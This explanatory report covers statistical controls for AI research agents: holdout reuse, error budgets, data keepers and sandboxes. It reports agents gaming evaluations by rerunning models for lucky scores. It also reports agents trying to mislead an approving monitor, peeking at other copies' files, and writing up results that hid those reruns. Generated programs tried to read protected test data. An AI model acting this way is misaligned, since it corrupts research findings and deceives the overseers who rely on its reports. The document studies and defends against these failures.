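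For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about once in a thousand times. In the audit, the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

A separate monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

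The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Removing deliberate reruns also leaves most of the statistical problem, because honest tests of many different methods can produce lucky scores.

### The best of about 150 scores

Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

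A rough calculation shows how large this bias could be. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Among 150 equally good methods, the highest score would be about 9 points too high on one such benchmark, or about 5 points on the average of four. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods ran on the same questions and many were variations on one approach.

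The human ideas had much less chance to benefit from luck. There were only about four per failure, the researchers averaged each idea's score over three training runs, and the people who proposed the ideas could not see a score and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents.

For two of the failures, the researchers checked the leaderboard by auditing methods from different parts of the ranking. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

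| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in material that a model reads, the middle method gained 6.2 points and the winner gained 6.6. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle method. The search therefore found methods that worked, but much of the ranking among the better ones may reflect chance or features of the benchmarks. With only four methods for each type of failure, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether progress stops near the middle or continues too slowly to measure.

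### Write-ups that left out the reruns

In the first two Anthropic projects, researchers found the lucky reruns by examining what the agents had done. Someone who read only an agent's own report might never learn of them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of this kind by the research organization Epoch AI. They gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

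On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. Its method also slowed training considerably, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown. Fable 5 reported an improvement that was not real.

After struggling to make progress, both models reran nearly identical training runs. The transcripts show that both recognized the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

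Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In each case, an error budget based on Sol's write-up would have counted none of its reruns. The write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the methods relied on.

Epoch AI's test covered one task and two models, so it cannot show how common misleading write-ups are. But agents also selected lucky runs in both Anthropic projects, which used different models and tasks, so the behaviour is unlikely to be unique to that test. Models may differ in how much they do this. The company Prime Intellect found large differences in how carefully models ran experiments and how they interpreted noisy results.

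### A research agent that rewrites its own code

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Weco AI in which one agent proposes changes to the code that controls a research agent's searches. The changed agent then works on a set of research tasks, guided by public scores, and the system grades its final solutions on private data. If the grade is higher than the best so far, the changed version becomes the new starting point.

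In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public scores, so a rule based on those scores would have favoured them.

However, the private data did not stay fresh. The agent that wrote the changes read the grades of earlier versions before proposing the next, so for that agent they were a reused holdout. The acceptance rule also had no significance threshold. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky comparison could lead to a worse agent being installed and derail the rest of the search.

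They therefore tested three versions, and a research agent that Weco's engineers had built, on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. The table shows average scores with one standard error, and higher is better.

| Agent | Programming contests | Kaggle contests | Weather forecasting | Machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
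| After five accepted rewrites | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| After all seven | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Built by engineers | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The first five rewrites together improved all four scores by more than 2.5 standard errors of the difference, although the weather result comes from only three runs per agent. This is good evidence that the search found real improvements. The last two rewrites raised the private grade again, but outside the search they clearly improved only the programming contest score. The other three scores changed by less than one standard error.

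A change to the scoring may also explain part of the rise in the private grade. On one task, a single failed test case crashed the scoring program for every case, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was a legitimate repair, but it makes earlier and later grades harder to compare.

The final agent also had a rule meant to keep it from choosing a solution that scored high by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks and found that it had never changed a choice, because the penalty left the candidates in the same order, though someone reading the code could easily have mistaken it for a working safeguard.

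### Few runs and measures the laboratories chose

Long searches are expensive, so laboratories rarely repeat them enough to measure an error rate. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent was also better at improving other agents. Three searches with the improved agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, and three with the engineers' agent ended at 0.782. They call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would cost too much. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered, but they ran each condition once, and the differences between conditions were smaller than those between repeated runs of the same condition.

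The two Anthropic projects also lack a control group to show what the safeguards achieved. The second project used a newer model, different tasks and several new safeguards at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. A direct test would be to run the same search with and without one safeguard, then compare the reported gains on fresh data.

Chen and colleagues found that the measured gain depended heavily on the benchmark. A team of agents that saw scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on it. The team's winning method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made performance worse by 12% on a third. In similar experiments with three jailbreak benchmarks, which test models with disguised harmful requests, the agents' methods also had almost no average benefit on benchmarks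 the agents had not optimized for.

Safety checks can miss harm if they are too imprecise. Each method had to pass tests of general ability, but the tests could reliably detect only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell with every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Such a consistent decline suggests that the training did some harm.

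In another experiment, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The safest version scored 48, but it refused more harmless requests than the untrained model, so the researchers rejected it. The best version they accepted scored 22. If they had not measured refusals, they would have reported more than twice the improvement.

That experiment used the Petri audit as the score to optimize, so the audit was no longer an independent final test. Chen and colleagues did the same when they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% was picked from repeated runs on the same audit, so it could have the same upward bias as the best of 150 benchmark scores.

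## The oversight that the guarantees require

In Anthropic's second project, Chen and colleagues froze each method's description before training and hid the test questions from their agents. The theorems on false discoveries hold only under conditions like these, and an agent can violate most of the conditions without any sign of it in the final report. An overseer therefore has to make someone other than the agent responsible for ensuring that each condition is met, and keep records that an outsider can check.

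### Conditions and controls

In the table, the data keeper is the person or team that holds the protected data and runs the tests on them.

| Condition | What an agent can do to break it | Control | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test data had no influence on the candidate | Open the file, copy test records into the training data, or start from a system tuned on them | Store the data where the agent's code cannot reach them, and trace the origin of all training data | A security engineer, from the log of file accesses |
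| The hypothesis is fixed before its test | Change the outcome, the exclusions or the prompt after seeing a result | Keep a time-stamped copy of the code and the analysis plan, and treat any later change as a new hypothesis | Any reader who can compare that copy with the report |
| Every query counts | Repeat a test until it passes, restart under a new account, or declare only the best of many tests | Let only one program read the data, and have it record each query before it answers | The data keeper, by comparing that record with the access log |
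| Replies reveal no more than the theorem allows | Read exact scores, error messages or plots | Reply in a fixed format, with yes or no or a noisy score | An auditor who reads everything the agent received |
| The p-value or e-value is valid | Choose an unsuitable test, count related records separately, or weaken the baseline | Have the data keeper run one fixed test against an approved baseline | A statistician who tries the test on cases with no real difference |
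| The data still have some budget left | Keep querying past the limit, or carry on in a new project | Set a retirement rule in advance, then replace the data | The data keeper, from the query record and the collection dates |

Which controls matter most depends on the method. If every test uses fresh data, the agent can see detailed results afterwards, because its next test will use records it has never queried. Limiting feedback is essential when tests reuse the same records, as in REUSE.

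Separating the data used to generate hypotheses from the data used to confirm them is an old idea. *Reducing the probability of false positive research findings by pre-publication validation* (Daumer, Held and colleagues, 2008) describes how a research centre split its large multiple sclerosis database in this way. Independent verification is rarer, at least among research agents. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that ran the whole research loop by themselves. Only one, which predates language-model agents, had an externally validated check inside the loop.

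### One budget for each dataset

A single error budget has to cover every agent that uses a dataset, because information from the data can still be used after the agent that obtained it has stopped running. Suppose a laboratory runs ten copies of an agent on one holdout and allows each a 5% chance of making any false discovery. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery among the ten is about 40%. If the copies share findings, each copy's hypotheses depend on answers that the others received, and a correction that counts only its own queries is too lenient.

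Restarting an agent causes the same problem. An agent limited to 50 queries per session could make 1,000 over 20 sessions, with each session inheriting the code and notes of the one before. A later project also inherits information about the data if it starts with a system that an earlier project selected using that data.

In *The Everlasting Database*, Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018) argue that limits on individual users are nearly impossible to enforce, because people can open extra accounts or work in groups, and published results pass information from one analyst to another. The database they designed therefore does not distinguish between users, and its accuracy guarantee covers the whole sequence of queries, whoever sends them.

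*Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* notes that under alpha-investing, the database's administrator must maintain the order of the studies and assign each investigator's error level. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* adds that independent teams may query a shared database at different times, and that their overlapping data can make the results depend on one another in arbitrary ways. When results are related like this, e-LOND is safer than LORD because it works under any dependence between them, provided that each test is valid by itself.

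Isolating the copies simplifies the accounting. If ten copies exchange nothing and all start from a system chosen without the protected data, the keeper can give each a tenth of the error budget and count its history separately. The overseer then has to prevent the copies from reading one another's files, which some of Gao and Xiao's agents did in a trial run.

### Leaks that no budget counts

A budget covers only what passes through the data keeper's program. A language model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training, and an agent may find a public copy of the data online or inside a software library, but the ledger records neither.

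A stricter threshold offers little protection against memorized answers. Suppose the current system is right on 80% of 10,000 records, and a candidate is identical except that it has memorized the answers to 3% of them. The candidate corrects about 60 of the current system's mistakes and makes no new ones. The measured gain is 0.6 percentage points, but a sign test on 60 wins and no losses gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸. This p-value passes REUSE's threshold even after 50 rounds and three promotions, although the candidate would be no better on new records.

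Outsiders usually cannot rule out this kind of leak, because only the company that trained the model can search its training data. The best defence is to use records that were collected after that training ended and never published. If the data are already public, the overseer can cut off the agent's internet access and check which datasets come with its software, but neither step affects what the model memorized in training.

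### Sargsyan's enforcement system

Sargsyan built a system that enforces several of these controls in software. Its outer layer, which manages the error budget, is written in Haskell, a language that checks the type of every operation before a program runs. Only one operation can test a hypothesis, and it runs the experiment, computes LORD's threshold, makes the decision and updates the budget. The types make it impossible to run a test through this layer without updating the budget. An ordinary statistics library cannot prevent a skipped update, because a program can use it to compute LORD's threshold and then ignore the result.

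The inner layer is a fixed test harness that the outer layer generates before the language model writes any code. The model fills in a few functions, including one that optimizes a classifier. The harness gives that function only the exploration data and keeps the resulting classifier. It then loads the validation records reserved for that hypothesis and runs the statistical test itself, so the model cannot choose a more favourable test.

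The model's code could still open a file the harness did not give it. Sargsyan therefore built a sandbox in which the validation files do not exist. Any program the code launches has the same restricted view of the disk.

To test the sandbox, Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 programs for each of two datasets under an adversarial prompt. The prompt rewarded only validation accuracy, told the model to load any validation data it could find, and gave the exact location of the file. One program failed to compile. The other 99 all tried to read the file, and all of them succeeded without the sandbox and failed inside it. Another 100 programs, written under ordinary instructions that also gave the location, did not try to read the file.

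This is good evidence that the sandbox stops code from reading a protected file, but it does not show how often agents would try to cheat without an adversarial prompt to do so. Sargsyan tested the sandbox separately from the main system, which does not use it yet. The sandbox cannot stop code from rebuilding a public dataset from a software library, although none of the programs attempted this. The model also writes the function that supplies the baseline, and a deliberately weak baseline would make any change look like an improvement.

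A case study on the wine data shows why budget accounting is not enough. A t-test on overlapping splits gave p-values below 0.0001 for three of five changes, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate records gave p-values between 0.125 and 1, and none passed. According to Sargsyan, one of the three changes, rescaling the inputs, does help on these data, so the valid test had too few records to detect a real improvement.

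Much of the formal verification concerns a smaller risk. Sargsyan proved that rounding errors cannot make the program overspend its budget if the settings leave a small margin. In the example without that margin, the overspend was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which would never matter in practice. The validity of the p-values matters far more, but it is the only one of the four conditions that Sargsyan lists as assumed, supported by a simulation.

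### Paying for tests with new data

Giving each hypothesis its own records uses up a dataset quickly. *The Quality Preserving Database* (Aharoni, Neuvirth and Rosset, 2011) proposes a shared database in which researchers contribute new data in exchange for each test, so that earlier tests do not reduce the power of later ones.

*Generalized Alpha Investing* illustrates the idea with two researchers. Researcher A needs 857 records to detect an effect with 90% power at a threshold of 0.05. Because Researcher B has already run a test at 0.001, the manager lowers A's threshold to 0.049, and A now needs 863 records for the same power. B can either add the six extra records to the database or pay for their collection.

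In the general scheme, paying for c new records gives a test a threshold equal to a fraction 1 − q^c of the remaining alpha-wealth, where q is a constant slightly below 1. With q = 0.999 and a wealth of 0.05, 100 records give a threshold of about 0.0048. The alpha-wealth shrinks exponentially as records accumulate, but many common tests can use the larger database to detect the same effect at a threshold that also shrinks exponentially. The number of new records that such a test requires therefore never rises above a fixed limit, however many tests came before it.

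Users can sometimes run tests without adding any data. Aharoni and Rosset simulated 100 tests on a database that began with 2,000 records. In a version that adds alpha-wealth after every discovery, tests usually required no new records after the first discovery. This version found the same real effects as the original, 9.7 per run on average, but made 0.12 false discoveries per run instead of 0.03.

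Rosset suggests in *Quality preserving and everlasting databases* that diabetes researchers could use such a database to replicate genetic findings. Each replication would require fewer than five new samples, whereas a group working alone would need hundreds. Researchers would learn only whether a result was significant, not its p-value.

Rosset acknowledges that the method does not handle tests chosen in light of earlier results, which is how an agent chooses its tests. Javanmard and Montanari note that the method also assumes old and new records are of the same quality and come from the same population. New patients from a different hospital could violate that assumption.

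Woodworth and colleagues extended the idea to adaptive queries. Their database holds two samples and compares each query's average on both. If the averages agree closely, the database returns one of them with a little noise added and charges a fee that falls with each query. If they disagree, the analyst has probably overfitted, so the database releases both samples for unrestricted use and buys two new ones, each three times as large. The analyst whose query triggered the replacement pays whatever earlier fees do not cover. The total cost of M queries grows roughly as log M if the analyst fixed them in advance, and at most as about √M if each depends on earlier answers.

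The constants in the proof mean that this design needs a lot of data. For all answers to be within five percentage points of the truth with 97.5% probability, the database must start with about 73,000 records, and the fees for the first 200 queries would buy another 226,000. A laboratory with less data could still adopt the retirement rule and replace a holdout when its results diverge from those on a second sample.

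### False discovery control in audits of model behaviour

Safety auditors also test many hypotheses, and increasingly use language models to propose them. An auditing agent might notice a few worrying replies and report a general pattern that does not exist. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measured how often this happens. The agents in the study looked for patterns such as a model writing longer recipes in French than in English, or tending to draw cats of a certain colour. With auditing methods that relied on the agent's judgement, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false.

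The researchers then added a statistical filter called e-BH, which ranks hypotheses by their e-values and accepts the strongest k if each has an e-value of at least K/(αk). Here K is the maximum number of hypotheses and α is the target false discovery rate. With K = 20 and α = 0.1, a single discovery needs an e-value of 200, but five discoveries need only 40 each. The filter brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target but reduced true discoveries by 36%. Part of that loss probably comes from the design, which reserved half of the queries for testing.

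The DISCO method recovers some statistical power by using the number of hypotheses actually tested instead of a maximum set beforehand. That number must not depend on lucky results, so the agent that picks the next hypothesis sees only a rough category for the evidence on each earlier one. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

An auditor can collect fresh data more easily than most researchers, because the model can answer new prompts at any time. Madras and colleagues estimated the error rates by retesting each reported pattern with 100 new queries. However, the behaviours they studied were harmless, and a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompts the agent wrote. An audit for deception would also have to consider whether the model behaves differently when tested.

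### A plan for 20,000 records and 200 ideas

Suppose an overseer has 20,000 labelled records for judging changes to a classifier, in addition to its training data. An agent will propose 200 ideas, of which ten are real improvements and the rest make no difference. Any two versions of the classifier disagree on about 10% of records. The overseer could divide the records as follows:

1. **Exploration set (5,000 records).** The agent can read these records and test on them freely. It submits an idea only if the measured gain is at least one standard error, or about 0.45 percentage points. About 30 of the 190 worthless ideas pass by luck, so with the real improvements roughly 40 go forward.
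2. **Gated set (10,000 records).** The data keeper freezes each submitted version and compares it with the current one using REUSE, with a 5% error budget for the whole run. The agent learns only whether the new version replaced the old one.
3. **Final set (5,000 records).** When the search is over, the keeper opens this set once and measures the total gain over the original classifier.

By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest detectable gain at the gate rises from 1.0 point for the first idea to 2.2 points for the fortieth, which comes after three promotions.

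The overseer could instead use all 20,000 records to test the 200 ideas on fresh data. Each idea would get 100 records, and the two versions would disagree on about ten of those records. Even if the new version did better on all ten, the p-value would be about 0.001, which fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025. This plan would confirm almost none of the ideas, however good they were.

A fairer comparison keeps the exploration set and divides the other 15,000 records among the ideas the agent submits. The table gives the smallest detectable gain for the last idea, assuming that three earlier ideas were promoted at the gate and that the fresh-data tests use a Bonferroni correction.

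| Ideas submitted | Gated set | Fresh records per idea | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 points | 3,000 | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 2.0 points | 750 | 4.0 points |
| 40 | 2.2 points | 375 | 6.0 points |
| 200 | 2.5 points | 75 | None |

The gate does much better when the agent submits many ideas. The approaches are about equal when it submits only two or three, and fresh data would then be the better choice because the agent could see its detailed results. The guarantee would also hold if someone told the agent its scores on earlier tests.

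The search could not have influenced the estimate of the total gain from the final set. If the first and last versions disagree on 15% of records, that estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points. If the gain is more than about 1.3 points smaller on the final set than on the gated set, that would be a reason to look for a leak. If the overseer dislikes the result and sends the agent back to work, the final set becomes exploration data, and the next attempt needs a new final set.

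The gated set also stops being useful eventually. After ten promotions, the limit for the fortieth idea would be 2.7 points. If the remaining ideas are likely to gain a point or less, the keeper should retire the set, release it for exploration and collect another.

Neither approach can confirm a half-point improvement tested on its own. If all ten real ideas had effects that small, five or six would pass the exploration screen along with the 30 worthless ones. The agent could submit them all as one bundle, which would gain about 2.7 points if the effects are additive, enough to pass the gate early in the run. The classifier would be better, but nobody would know which changes had helped.

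### What the controls cost

Strict control loses real discoveries. In Sargsyan's simulation, a fixed threshold of 0.05 produced about 160 more findings than LORD, of which 70 were real, so checking all the extra findings would take about 2.3 checks for each additional real effect. That is worthwhile when a check takes an hour of computing, but not when it takes a clinical trial. If checks are easy, an overseer can keep the longer list, as long as everyone treats its entries as candidates and tests them on fresh data before building on them.

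Later ideas also face stricter thresholds than earlier ones, so a good idea may fail because it came late. The data keeper can log rejected ideas and test the most promising again when new data arrive. Aharoni and Rosset suggest telling researchers in advance what a test can detect. The data keeper might offer a test with 90% power for free, or one with 99% power for $50. The researcher can then decide whether the extra power is worth $50.

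Another objection is that the controls slow the search, because an agent that receives only yes or no cannot tell why an idea failed. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as those with full scores, so the loss may be small. In the plan above, the agent also gets detailed feedback on all 200 ideas from the exploration set and consults the gate only about 40 times. Data cleaning is a harder problem, because an agent cannot correct errors in records it cannot see. It can use the exploration set to write cleaning rules for the keeper to apply to the protected data, but these rules may miss unusual errors.

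Readers would still need a rule for deciding which findings to believe if every analysis were published without controlling an error rate, as some would prefer. The published list would also omit the analyses that the agent would have run on different data. An agent that automatically builds on its accepted changes needs a decision before it can continue, when no reader is there to make one. Full reporting does, however, require no secrecy, discard no findings, and suit questions with several reasonable answers, such as whether trading volume means dollars or shares.

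Full reporting is often the only option for public datasets that many people have already used, because no protected records remain. Elsewhere, a laboratory can both protect records and report in full with little extra work, since the data keeper's ledger already contains most of the information for a full report. The laboratory can then apply the strict threshold to the changes that an agent builds on and the findings that the laboratory announces, while leaving the rest of the log open to anyone who wants to retest an idea.
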